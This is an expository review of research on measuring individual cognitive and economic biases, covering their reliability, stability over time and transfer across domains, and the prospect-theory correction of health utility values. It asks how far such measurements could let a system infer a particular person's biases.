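In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 108 studies and found tasks that measure 41 biases in individuals. No single set of tasks covers them all. The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, one of the best known, has six tasks. Three measure familiar biases: framing (answering differently when the same options are worded as losses rather than gains), overconfidence and sunk costs. In the other three, people apply stated rules for choosing a product, judge the probabilities of related events, and estimate how many of their peers approve of things like stealing.

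Other batteries include base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. In one item from Berthet's *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021), a study has 4 male and 996 female participants. Dominique, a participant picked at random, is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes cruising with friends, loud music and beer. Test-takers estimate the probability that Dominique is a man. Berthet counted any answer above 0.4% as biased and scored people by the share of biased answers they gave across four such items.

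This is too strict, because the description is evidence. If it fits men 20 times as often as women, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the person is a man at about 7%. Other researchers only ask which sex is more likely, and "woman" is then right unless the description fits men more than 249 times as often. Some items are less clear-cut. In one from *Base-rate neglect (statistical)*, 930 of 1,000 people prefer the film "Love Actually" and 70 prefer "Star Wars". The official answer for a physics student who stays at home playing video games is "Love Actually". That is wrong if the description fits "Star Wars" fans 14 times as often as "Love Actually" fans, which is conceivable.

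The sunk cost fallacy means carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it. UBC Sauder's guide to the battery, *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, quotes an item in which you order a big dessert after a large meal, and after a few bites you are full and would rather not eat any more. You answer on a scale from 1 (most likely to eat more) to 6 (most likely to stop), and your score is your average over ten such items. Another test asks whether you would keep watching a bad film in a hotel room if you had paid $6.95 for it, and whether you would if it were free. Only people who would keep watching the paid film but not the free one count as biased, since those who would watch both may just not mind bad films.

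A wrong answer does not always identify the bias. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) discusses a problem in which Lori has just won three times in a row on a slot machine that pays out one time in ten. The gambler's fallacy is to think that her next win is now less likely than usual, but researchers have also marked people down for it when they made the opposite mistake and thought a win was more likely. The competence battery has a similar problem with overconfidence. The overconfidence score depends on the absolute gap between a person's average confidence and the percentage they get right (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018, *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*). Someone 10 points overconfident gets the same score as someone 10 points underconfident, so an assistant that had only the score would not know which way to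 correct.

### The case for a general competence

In the 1990s, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West began looking for shared causes of these errors. They reasoned that if errors were only momentary lapses, someone who failed one test would be no more likely than anyone else to fail the next. They found that people who made some errors were more likely to make certain others, so lapses could not be the whole explanation. They later helped build a three-hour battery of 20 subtests that gives each person a score called a "Rationality Quotient".

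The tasks in Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff's 2007 adult competence battery correlated at only 0.16 on average, but a single factor explained 30% of the variation in scores. People with higher total scores also reported somewhat fewer bad outcomes, such as losing a home to foreclosure.

Parker and colleagues have the best evidence that this competence lasts. They followed 146 people who took a youth version of the battery at 19 and the adult version at 30. Total scores correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. This is impressive after 11 years, especially as the questions had changed. But a system that corrects for a particular bias needs people's scores on that bias to be stable, and most of the scores on individual biases were not stable. The figures in the last column of the table include the standard correction for noise.

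| Task | Reliability at 19 | Reliability at 30 | Correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Recognising social norms | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Resistance to framing | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Consistency in risk perception | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Under- or overconfidence | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

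The most stable task does not measure a bias in the usual sense. In one of its questions, Lisa wants the Blu-ray player with the highest average rating, and participants decide which one she should choose. This requires only following the instruction and averaging some numbers. Without this task, the correlation between total scores falls to 0.35.

Noise could explain the weak results for framing and sunk costs, which the youth version measured badly. It had only two sunk-cost questions, so the corrected correlation for sunk costs could be anything from 0.07 to more than 1. Both versions measured overconfidence reliably, yet the scores were unrelated, so noise does not explain that result. The youth version's questions covered general knowledge, drugs and sexual health, while the adult version's were drawn from advice books on subjects such as money and health. Berthet and de Gardelle list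 two studies that retested people's overconfidence with the same tasks and found correlations of 0.47 and 0.54. The change of subject may therefore have mattered, although how well people judge their own knowledge could also have changed over 11 years.

As with risk-taking tasks, carelessness may account for some of the agreement between scores. The battery's framing score is the average gap between a person's answers to two descriptions of the same choice, regardless of direction, so careless answers look like susceptibility to framing. Berthet argued that only gaps in the direction predicted by prospect theory should count. In his first study, scoring framing this way cut its reliability from 0.50 to 0.15, so most of what the original score had measured consistently was something other than susceptibility to framing. With more and better questions, the change in scoring reduced reliability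 much less, from 0.81 to 0.74.

### Reliable measures that hardly agree

Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, gave 243 undergraduates new multi-question tests of seven biases. Besides overconfidence, base-rate neglect and sunk costs, these were:

- anchoring, where a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it;
- belief bias, where people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable;
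- hindsight bias, where an event seems more predictable once it has happened;
- outcome bias, where people judge a decision by how it turned out.

The students as a group showed every bias, and every measure except the one for hindsight had a reliability above 0.70. But the correlations between biases were all below 0.20. For two measures with reliabilities of at least 0.70, correcting for noise can raise a correlation of 0.20 only to 0.29, so even perfect measures of those two biases would share at most about 8% of their variation. The students differed consistently on each bias, but most of those differences were specific to that bias.

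Berthet found similar results. Most of his first eight measures were too noisy to be informative, so he improved several. In a sample of 104 people, his new measures of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.85, and the correlations between them ranged from −0.10 to 0.08. A strong general factor would have shown up in a sample of that size, but a true correlation of 0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed.

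These findings conflict less with the competence research than they seem to, because the two groups of researchers used different tasks. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, gave people the six competence tasks plus four that measured anchoring, outcome bias, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports what one already thinks) and availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). The six competence tasks could reasonably be combined into a single score, but two factors fitted all ten tasks better. The researchers interpreted one factor as gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing the rules of probability, and the other as "contaminated mindware", Stanovich's term for harmful habits of thought such as seeing everything from one's own point of view. So whether a general competence appears depends partly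 on which tasks researchers use. Ceschi et al. (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, similarly object that most earlier one- and two-factor results came from studies with few bias tasks.

Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (2022), found that a single factor best fit their tasks in two studies. But the factor was weak, and numeracy and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to look for evidence against one's own views) largely explained it. According to Berthet and de Gardelle, scores on these tasks also did not predict job satisfaction, bad life outcomes or colleagues' ratings of a person's decisions. A system might do as well using a short mathematics test as using this factor.

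### How much of it is intelligence

Total scores on the adult competence battery correlate at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues gave 331 young adults, about half of whom had never been to college, four reasoning tests and ten tests of cognitive ability. They estimated a common factor for rationality and another for general intelligence, which removes most of the measurement noise. The two factors correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variation. A model that treated them as a single factor fitted the data significantly worse.

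Their rationality factor mainly measured reasoning about probability. It explained 74% of the variation in the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It explained only 11% of the variation in the Wason selection task, where people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule.

Burgoyne and colleagues left their fourth test out of the factor because its results went in the opposite direction from the one expected. It was one of two tests of base-rate neglect, and it used numerical problems, while the other used problems like Dominique's. In one numerical problem, 1% of people have skin cancer and a test gives the right result 99.5% of the time. A patient who tests positive has a 67% chance of having cancer, because there are about half as many false alarms as real cases detected. People who did better on the problems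 like Dominique's were, on average, slightly further from the right answer on the numerical ones (a correlation of 0.16). People with higher scores on Raven's matrices were also further from it (0.32).

One possible reason is that a blind guess can be closer to the right answer than the classic error of ignoring the base rate. In the cancer problem, guessing 50% is off by 17 points, whereas making the classic error and answering 99.5% is off by about 32. However, Burgoyne and colleagues tried other ways of scoring the test and got similar results. Learning from Dominique's problem who neglects base rates would have made a system worse at interpreting how the same people read a medical test.

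Knowing someone's general ability, the part of rationality that does generalise, improves a guess about how often they will make mistakes, so it may help in setting β, the measure of noise in Boltzmann rationality. But an assistant also needs to identify which mistake a person is making, and two people with the same low score may err in opposite directions on the same question.

### The same bias in a different story

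Even if biases are unrelated to one another, each could still carry over from one decision to another. A system would then have to measure each bias separately, but only once. Aczel and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by giving people different problems about the same bias.

The first study used two newly written versions of 13 well-known bias tasks. Each of its 1,279 participants, mostly Hungarian university students, took one version. All the problems were about business decisions and had four possible answers, one of them right. Only the wording differed between versions. In the second study, 527 people recruited online each took one of three tests covering seven biases. These problems came from earlier research, where psychologists had treated them as interchangeable. The table gives the percentage of people who avoided each of the seven biases that appeared in both studies.

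| Bias | Study 1, version 1 | Study 1, version 2 | Study 2, version 1 | Study 2, version 2 | Study 2, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 26 | 36 | 62 | 75 | 30 |
| Ignoring sample size | 15 | 14 | 28 | 17 | 82 |
| Base-rate neglect | 41 | 36 | 39 | 46 | 59 |
| Conjunction fallacy | 32 | 8 | 34 | 10 | 25 |
| Framing | 50 | 40 | 74 | 77 | 53 |
| Misreading a correlation | 24 | 17 | 38 | 57 | 32 |
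| Gambler's fallacy | 35 | 31 | 86 | 89 | 93 |

The versions differed significantly for eight of the 13 biases in the first study and for every bias except the gambler's fallacy in the second. The biases also grouped differently from version to version. In the second study, for example, base-rate neglect shared a factor with the gambler's fallacy in one version but with the conjunction fallacy in another.

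Error rates can change so much between versions of a problem that even a system that needed only the population average would be badly misled. In one version of the sunk-cost problem, 25% of people carried on because of what they had already spent, and in another 70% did. A system that learned the bias from the first version would expect 25% of people in the second to carry on by mistake, and would conclude that another 45% really wanted to continue.

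The average can shift without changing how people rank. Aczel and colleagues could not check the ranking directly because nobody took two versions. They avoided that design because people who recognise a similar problem try to answer it consistently. But everyone also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) If two problems measure the same bias, success on each should be related to this test in roughly the same way. In the second study, the correlations for the three sunk-cost problems were 0.09, 0.23 and −0.18, so people who scored higher on the test tended to be better at ignoring sunk costs in one story and worse in another.

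### Are single questions too noisy to tell?

Berthet objects that Aczel and colleagues used one question for each bias, which makes the scores unreliable and different versions hard to compare. This is a fair criticism of some of their results. In the first study, base-rate neglect correlated at 0.23 with the reflection test in one version and at zero in the other, perhaps because the second question was poor. Noise would also make the factors unreliable. But it cannot explain the differences in average accuracy, because those come from hundreds of people, or a correlation that changes sign, because independent noise only moves correlations towards zero.

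Tests that ask each person several questions about one bias provide the comparison that Aczel and colleagues lacked. Reliability is higher when the answers agree more closely, so the average correlation between two questions can be calculated from it. Teovanovic and colleagues' eight sunk-cost questions had a reliability of 0.76, which implies an average correlation of 0.28. For the ten questions in the adult competence battery, the original reliability of 0.54 implies 0.10. Berthet tried two sets of five questions, with reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.08, which imply 0.10 and 0.02.

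Adding questions therefore makes the average more reliable, as Berthet says, but it doesn't make the average a good guide to the next decision. On these figures, a person's score on the eight questions would explain about 22% of the differences in how people answer a ninth, and the score on the ten would explain about 6% of the differences on an eleventh. Some of the rest is unpredictable noise in the new answer. Some may be a stable reaction to the particular story, and researchers would have to ask the same question again to separate the two. In the competence battery, sunk-cost scores correlated at 0.61 with a retest, slightly more than the 0.54 expected if the questions shared one bias and everything else was noise. This hints at stable reactions to particular stories, but people may also have remembered their answers.

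People can have good reasons to change their answers when a problem is given a new story. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the story may bring to mind a different strategy or change which answer is right. They adapted the slot-machine problem into one about a broker whose deals make a profit 60% of the time but who has just failed nine times in a row. The official answer is that the tenth deal still has a 60% chance. But unlike a slot machine's fixed odds, a broker's success rate can fall, and at a 60% rate, nine deals in a row would all fail only about once in 3,800 tries. A sensible person might therefore put the chance below 60%, an answer the options did not include. Outside the laboratory, an observer rarely knows whether a person is assuming that the odds are fixed or that they can change.

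Two papers from 2024 tested confirmation bias with several tasks per person and reached different conclusions. *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, the preprint of *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (2024), describes giving 200 people nine tasks adapted from three classic experiments on how people test a hypothesis and, as its title indicates, reports a common factor. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, compared biases in searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it. The three were fairly correlated, but not enough to form a reliable general factor, and the paper concludes that confirmation bias has several largely independent parts. Even the common factor in the first paper comes only from laboratory hypothesis-testing tasks, which differ from one another much less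 than a quiz differs from a decision about a pension.

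## Seventeen economic biases measured twice in the same Americans

Reasoning batteries leave out many of the biases that economists use to explain financial decisions, and most studies of those biases tested people only once. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, measured a wider set of biases in a nationally representative sample and repeated the survey three years later. Their data show whether a person's biases last and whether someone with one bias tends to have others. They also measured two of the biases in two domains each, which allows a small test of transfer.

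Stango and Zinman surveyed 845 American adults in 2014 and again in 2017. The survey covered 17 sources of bias, eight of which can go in either direction, for a total of 25 measures. For example, one question asked for the chance that a fair coin will land heads after nine heads in a row. Answers below 50% counted as the gambler's fallacy, and answers above 50% as the opposite error, belief in a "hot hand". To measure loss aversion, they asked whether people would take a coin flip that wins $80 or loses $50, and whether they would take it six times. Anyone who refused either offer counted as loss averse.

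Stango and Zinman count any departure from a standard economic benchmark as a bias, so some of the biases they measured may reflect preferences rather than errors. The payoffs were hypothetical, except in one test of memory. An online appendix to *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable* compares the results with those of studies that used real payoffs, and the results were nearly identical on a test of how consistently people choose.

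### Stable shares and changeable people

The share of people with a given bias hardly changed in three years. Averaged over the 25 measures, it was 43% in 2014 and 42% in 2017, and it changed by no more than seven percentage points on any measure. Individuals also look stable at first, since 73% of the time a person had the same result for a given bias (biased or unbiased) in both years.

But many of these matches would occur by chance. If 85% of people have a bias in each year, 74.5% will get the same result twice even if their two answers are unrelated. The same calculation for all 25 measures gives an average of about 64%, so the observed 73% is only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows eight of the biases. Narrow bracketing means deciding on linked gambles one at a time, and ambiguity aversion means avoiding bets with unknown odds. The last column gives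 the correlation after an attempt to remove noise.

| Bias | Biased, 2014 | Biased, 2017 | Same result twice | Expected by chance | Correlation | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 64% | 60% | 69% | 53% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Narrow bracketing | 59% | 62% | 65% | 52% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 74% | 76% | 72% | 62% | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Underestimating growth of savings | 44% | 41% | 78% | 51% | 0.49 | 1.04 |
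| Underestimating loan interest | 51% | 53% | 59% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Present bias, money | 26% | 25% | 64% | 62% | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Present bias, snacks | 14% | 17% | 77% | 74% | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Forgetting a planned task | 82% | 76% | 69% | 67% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| **Average of all 25** | 43% | 42% | 73% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Although 31% of people switched category between 2014 and 2017, the share who were loss averse fell by only four points because the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. These figures imply that about 73% of people who were loss averse in 2014 were also loss averse in 2017, compared with nearly 40% of those who had not been. An economist could therefore rely on the 2014 survey to estimate how many Americans are loss averse, but it would be much less useful to an assistant that needs to know whether a particular client is.

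Even the population shares have been shown to be stable only when people answer the same questions both times. Aczel and colleagues found that such shares can change greatly when a problem is given a new story. Stango and Zinman looked only at whether people had a bias, because many of their tasks were too coarse to measure its size. Their results therefore don't show whether anyone's λ stayed the same.

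Stango and Zinman correlated the 2014 and 2017 scores on each bias to see whether people kept their rank. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.59 and averaged 0.33. That average is similar to the correlations for patience (0.29) and for caution in choosing between jobs with safe and risky incomes (0.38) in the same people, but far below the 0.75 for a reasoning test in which people complete series of numbers.

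### Using other biases to remove the noise

Stango and Zinman used instrumental variables, a standard technique in economics, to separate real change from noise. For each bias, they used the same person's scores on the other biases as instruments.

With a single instrument, the technique amounts to comparing two correlations. Suppose people's loss aversion in 2017 correlates at 0.20 with some other bias measured in 2017, and their loss aversion in 2014 correlates at 0.16 with that same 2017 measure. Noise pulls both correlations towards zero in the same proportion, so it cancels out when we divide one by the other:

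estimated stability = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80

If nobody's loss aversion had changed, the two correlations would be equal and the ratio would be 1. Stango and Zinman used nearly all the other biases at once and ran the comparison in both directions. This raised the average correlation between rounds from 0.33 to 0.80, and for 14 of the 25 measures the estimate was statistically compatible with perfect stability.

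The method assumes that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other measures and to the noise in the same measure three years later. Shared response habits would break these assumptions, and whether they make the estimate too low or too high depends on how long they last. Suppose that without such habits the correlation across years would be 0.10 and the same-year correlation would be 0.20, so the true stability is 0.50. If some people rush through the 2017 survey and make careless mistakes on every task, this might raise only the same-year correlation, to 0.30, and the estimate would fall to 0.33. If some people always pick the first option on the screen in both 2014 and 2017, both correlations might rise by 0.10. The estimate would then be 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, which is too high because it partly measures the stability of the habit.

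Stango and Zinman argue that any such errors probably make their estimates too low. As a check, they added instruments from the same task as the bias, which were likely to share its noise. This lowered the estimate in four of six cases, including from 0.97 to 0.45 for one measure of inconsistent choice. The check is good evidence about noise that two measures share within one survey, but it does not rule out habits that last for years.

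A more serious problem is that the ratio depends only on the part of a bias that it shares with other biases. Suppose half of the variation in loss aversion comes from a lasting tendency that also affects other biases, and half comes from feelings about losses that are entirely different three years later. The true correlation between the rounds is then 0.50. But the ratio is 1, because those feelings are unrelated to the other biases and so drop out of both correlations, as noise does. Stango and Zinman ran a standard test of whether different instruments produce compatible estimates, but it would not detect this problem, because every instrument would produce the same wrong estimate.

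This matters because the biases share little with one another. All the other biases, together with demographics, cognitive skills, personality and measures of effort, explained only about 11% of the variation in a typical bias. Much of the rest is surely noise, but some could be real differences between people that changed between 2014 and 2017. Stango and Zinman found that people whose finances, households and life satisfaction had stayed steady did not have steadier biases. This counts against hardship or family upheaval as a cause of change, though biases could drift for other reasons. The true stability of a typical bias is probably well above 0.33, but the case for a figure as high as 0.80 is weaker than the case for correcting 0.33 upward.

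Even if 0.80 is right, a single score predicts a person's later bias poorly. The two averages imply a reliability of about 0.33 / 0.80 = 0.41. A typical score from 2014 would then correlate at 0.80 × √0.41 = 0.51 with the person's true bias in 2017, and so would explain about a quarter of the differences between people. If the low reliability is due to noise, a system could do better by measuring the bias several times.

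### Whether one bias predicts another

*We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020), a second paper on the same panel, examines how the biases relate to one another. It keeps one direction of each bias, which leaves 17 measures. The median person had 10 of the biases, and nobody had all 17.

They removed noise from these comparisons with a different method, which Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv published in 2019. It requires measuring everything twice, with unrelated noise in the two measurements. Researchers use one measurement as an instrument for its duplicate, then swap the two and combine the results to use all the data. The result is much the same as that of the standard correction for noise when the correlation between duplicates is used as the reliability.

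Stango and Zinman used the 2014 and 2017 surveys as the duplicate measurements. If people's biases changed in between, the method treats the change as noise and tends to overcorrect, so the corrected correlations may be too strong. Even so, they averaged only 0.13 across all 136 pairs of biases. Within six groups of biases that Stango and Zinman expected to be correlated, such as three kinds of overconfidence, the average was 0.25.

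Some of that 0.25 comes from scoring the same answers twice. Two of the biases are versions of one test of consistent choice, and their corrected correlation is 1.00. The other 16 related pairs average about 0.19. One kind of overconfidence also overlaps with underestimating how savings grow, because people had to say how many of three questions they had got right, and one of the three was the savings question. The corrected correlation between those two biases is 1.06, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

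Assuming a general tendency to be biased would also lead to the wrong prediction about loss aversion. People with higher cognitive skills showed less of most biases but were more loss averse (average correlation 0.25). Loss-averse people were also less prone to narrow bracketing (−0.40) and chose more consistently. An assistant would therefore tend to be wrong if it expected clients who make many other errors to be loss averse.

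Stango and Zinman then looked for common factors behind 29 measures, which covered the 17 biases, patience, risk aversion, cognitive skills and personality. They settled on eight factors, which explained 64% of the variation. The largest explained 23% and mainly reflected cognitive skills, along with overconfidence and mistakes about probability and interest. Others reflected inconsistent choices, impatience and attitudes to risk. Choosing eight was partly a matter of judgement, and Stango and Zinman acknowledge that one common rule would have justified five factors or only one. In the journal version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023), they left cognitive skills and personality out of the factor analysis and found four factors: beliefs, decision quality, discounting and attitudes to risk. The first two were strongly correlated, and both were more pronounced in people with lower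 cognitive skills.

Four factors would still be convenient, because a system could estimate four numbers for each person instead of 17. But all of these results concern whether different biases correlate with one another. As with the reasoning tests, a bias could hold across domains even if it were unrelated to every other bias. Conversely, two biases could correlate strongly in choices about money, and both could change in choices about health.

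### Two biases in two domains

Two pairs of measures in the panel come closer to testing transfer. One pair concerns compound interest. For savings, people said how much $200 would grow to in two years at 10% a year. The correct answer is $242, but a common answer was $240, which leaves out the interest on the first year's interest. For borrowing, they said what monthly payment they would expect on a four-year car loan of $10,000, and then what annual interest rate that payment implied. Stango and Zinman treat underestimating the growth of savings and the interest rate on the loan as two forms of exponential growth bias, a failure to appreciate compounding.

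After correcting for noise, Stango and Zinman estimated almost no correlation (−0.01) between underestimating how savings grow and underestimating what a loan costs. The loan question is harder, and many people may simply have guessed, but the correction should have accounted for random guessing. The two questions may call for different skills, in which case giving both errors the same name misled researchers about what would transfer. Either way, a system that measured the bias on savings accounts could not use it to interpret how the same people borrow.

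The other pair had a more encouraging correlation, 0.47, between present bias for money and present bias for snacks. Stango and Zinman measured the snack bias by asking whether people would choose a healthy snack for five weeks' time but an unhealthy one for today. However, present bias for money correlated at only 0.04 between the two rounds, and present bias for snacks at 0.26. With reliabilities that low, the correction raises a raw correlation of about 0.05 to 0.47, and a small sampling error would change the result greatly. Even if the 0.47 is accurate, the money task measured present bias too poorly to help much in predicting what anyone would eat.

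### The clusters that recur

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (*Econographics*, 2023) measured 21 behaviours in the same people, which helps to show which links between behaviours are reliable. Their representative sample of 1,000 American adults earned about $9 on average, depending partly on their choices. Eight of the behaviours concerned other people, such as generosity and willingness to punish, nine concerned risk, three concerned overconfidence and one was patience. The researchers took many of the measures twice within the survey and corrected for noise by the duplicate method. This avoids counting three years of change as noise, but it counts a mood that lasts the whole hour of the survey as a real trait.

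The 21 behaviours reduced to six components. The main surprise was that attitudes to risk in ordinary lotteries split into two largely independent clusters. One cluster contained the lowest price at which people would sell a lottery ticket and the sums of money they considered as good as various lotteries. The other contained the highest price they would pay for the same ticket and the size of prize that would make a lottery as good as a fixed sum. All these questions are about small money gambles, and a cautious person should both sell a ticket cheaply and refuse to pay much for one. Yet a system could predict little about how cautious someone is as a buyer from how cautious they are as a seller.

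Dean and Ortoleva, two of the same researchers, had earlier compared 11 behaviours in students. An early version of that work, *Is it All Connected?*, reduced choices about risk and uncertainty to three components. One combined ordinary risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and dislike of compound lotteries, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. Another combined loss aversion with the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The third covered two classic violations of expected utility theory, the common ratio and common consequence effects.

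Aversion to ambiguity and aversion to compound lotteries are correlated in both studies, so this is one of the safer links. But Dean and Ortoleva found that both were also correlated with ordinary risk aversion, while Chapman and colleagues found them largely unrelated to it. Links among the three kinds of overconfidence also recur, but less consistently. All three formed one component in *Econographics*. In Stango and Zinman's panel, overrating one's score on a quiz and overrating one's rank correlated at 0.46, but neither correlated much with being too certain of one's answers (0.19 and 0.06).

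Theory predicts several links that are missing or change from study to study. Loss aversion is supposed to explain the endowment effect, and Dean and Ortoleva found that the two occur together. Chapman and colleagues also found that it matters whether people are buying or selling, but the rest of their results did not fit the usual theories of loss aversion. In Stango and Zinman's panel, loss aversion was almost unrelated to ambiguity aversion (0.06) and to a preference for certainty (−0.06), although all three supposedly reflect a dislike of uncertainty. Dean and Ortoleva linked risk aversion to both discounting and present bias, but in the panel, patience was almost unrelated to either measure of risk aversion (−0.06 and 0.08).

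Some of this disagreement must come from differences in tasks and samples. For example, Stango and Zinman measured loss aversion with two yes-or-no questions, and Dean and Ortoleva studied students. But a system that relied on the links would face differences at least as large when it moved from a survey to real decisions.

### Standing in for an unmeasured bias

If two biases are correlated strongly enough, a system could measure one and infer the other. The best candidates in the panel are mistakes about chance. Participants estimated how likely 1,000 flips of a fair coin are to give between 481 and 519 heads. The right answer is 78%, but the average answer in the first round was 42%, because most people underestimate how reliably large samples come close to the expected proportion. This error correlated at 0.50 with the gambler's fallacy after correction for noise.

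With a perfect measure of the first error, a system could therefore explain 25% of the differences between people in the second. But scores on the question about 1,000 flips correlated at only 0.33 between rounds, so by the same method of correction, one answer would explain only about 8% of those differences (0.50² × 0.33). One score on the number-series test would explain about 24%, because the test's correlation with the gambler's fallacy was −0.56 and its reliability was 0.75. A reasoning test that has nothing to do with coins would therefore predict this fallacy better than a question about a closely related bias.

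A question about compound lotteries might substitute for one about ambiguity aversion, since the link between the two appeared in both studies that tested it. Loss aversion has no good substitute among the other 16 biases. The closest was narrow bracketing, but with a correlation of −0.40, even a perfect measure of narrow bracketing would explain only 16% of the differences in loss aversion.

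## Correcting health values with biases measured on money gambles

Health economists ask people how bad it would be to live with an illness, and the answers seem to contain biases that psychologists first measured with money. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a formula to remove these biases and tested it with parameters estimated from money gambles.

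Many countries use the answers to decide which treatments to fund. Health economists multiply years of life by a weight between 0 (dead) and 1 (full health) to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at a weight of 0.9 count as nine QALYs.

### From a gamble to a health value

The standard gamble is one way to find the weight. Suppose a woman imagines having back pain for the rest of her life. She can keep the pain for certain or take a treatment that gives her full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies p until she finds the two options equally good. If she follows expected utility theory, the value U of life with back pain is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p. If she would accept up to a 10% risk of death, p and U are both 0.90.

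Prospect theory interprets her answer differently. She takes life with back pain as her reference point, so full health is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U, which she weighs λ times as heavily. She also gives each probability a weight that can differ from the probability itself. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) described these weights with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

People weight probabilities at their stated values when γ is 1, but give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little when γ is somewhat below 1. In choices about money, Tversky and Kahneman found a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and a median λ of 2.25. At these values of γ, a 90% chance of a cure counts as 71%, and a 10% chance of death counts as 17%.

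The woman finds the gamble and the back pain equally good when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Solving for U gives the correction:

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

Her corrected value is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or about 0.65. She insisted on a 90% chance of a cure partly because she was loss averse and misweighted the odds, so the back pain must be worse for her than a value of 0.90 implies. Correcting for either bias alone would lower the value only to about 0.80.

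The table varies only λ and keeps the probability weights the same. It also shows a health service's cost per QALY for a £60,000 treatment that replaces ten years of back pain with ten years of full health.

| | Value of life with back pain | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.90 | 1.0 | £60,000 |
| λ = 1 | 0.81 | 1.9 | £31,000 |
| λ = 2.25 | 0.65 | 3.5 | £17,000 |
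| λ = 3 | 0.58 | 4.2 | £14,000 |

A health service that paid up to £25,000 per QALY would fund the treatment if λ were 2.25 but not if it were 1. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether people are as loss averse about health as they are about money. The correction also lowers the value of keeping people with back pain alive, with ten extra years for such a patient counting as 6.5 QALYs instead of 9.

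### Do different methods agree after correction?

Researchers can't observe the true value of life with back pain, so they check whether the correction makes different methods agree. In the certainty equivalence method, for example, people see a fixed gamble and name the certain outcome they consider just as good. This method should give the same values as the standard gamble but usually gives lower ones. In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, the correction removed this gap.

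The money parameters did much worse in a broader test. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, had 65 economics students value two health states, each at three durations, by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. This gave 60 comparisons between pairs of methods. Under expected utility with no discounting of later years, 44 of the 60 differences were statistically significant. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's money parameters left 33 significant, while parameters fitted to the students' own answers about health left 15. The fitted parameters had an advantage because the researchers chose them to make the methods agree on these same answers.

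The median answers for one health state, lasting 24 years, show what went wrong. In the standard gamble, the students wanted a 68% chance of full health before they would give up the certainty of that state. When another method had them compare two gambles, they found a 17% chance of full health as good as a 35% chance of the health state, with death otherwise in both. Under expected utility, this makes the state worth 0.17 / 0.35, or about 0.49. The table shows the results of applying both sets of parameters to these medians. Death is the reference point when both options are gambles, as in the best-fitting version by Bleichrodt and colleagues.

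| | Standard gamble | Gamble against gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Money parameters | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Parameters fitted to health answers | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Correcting with the parameters measured on money gambles reversed the gap and made it larger. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute this failure to probability weighting, because the students exaggerated small probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's figures imply. The fitted loss-aversion parameter λ, between 1.53 and 2.13, was not far below the figure for money.

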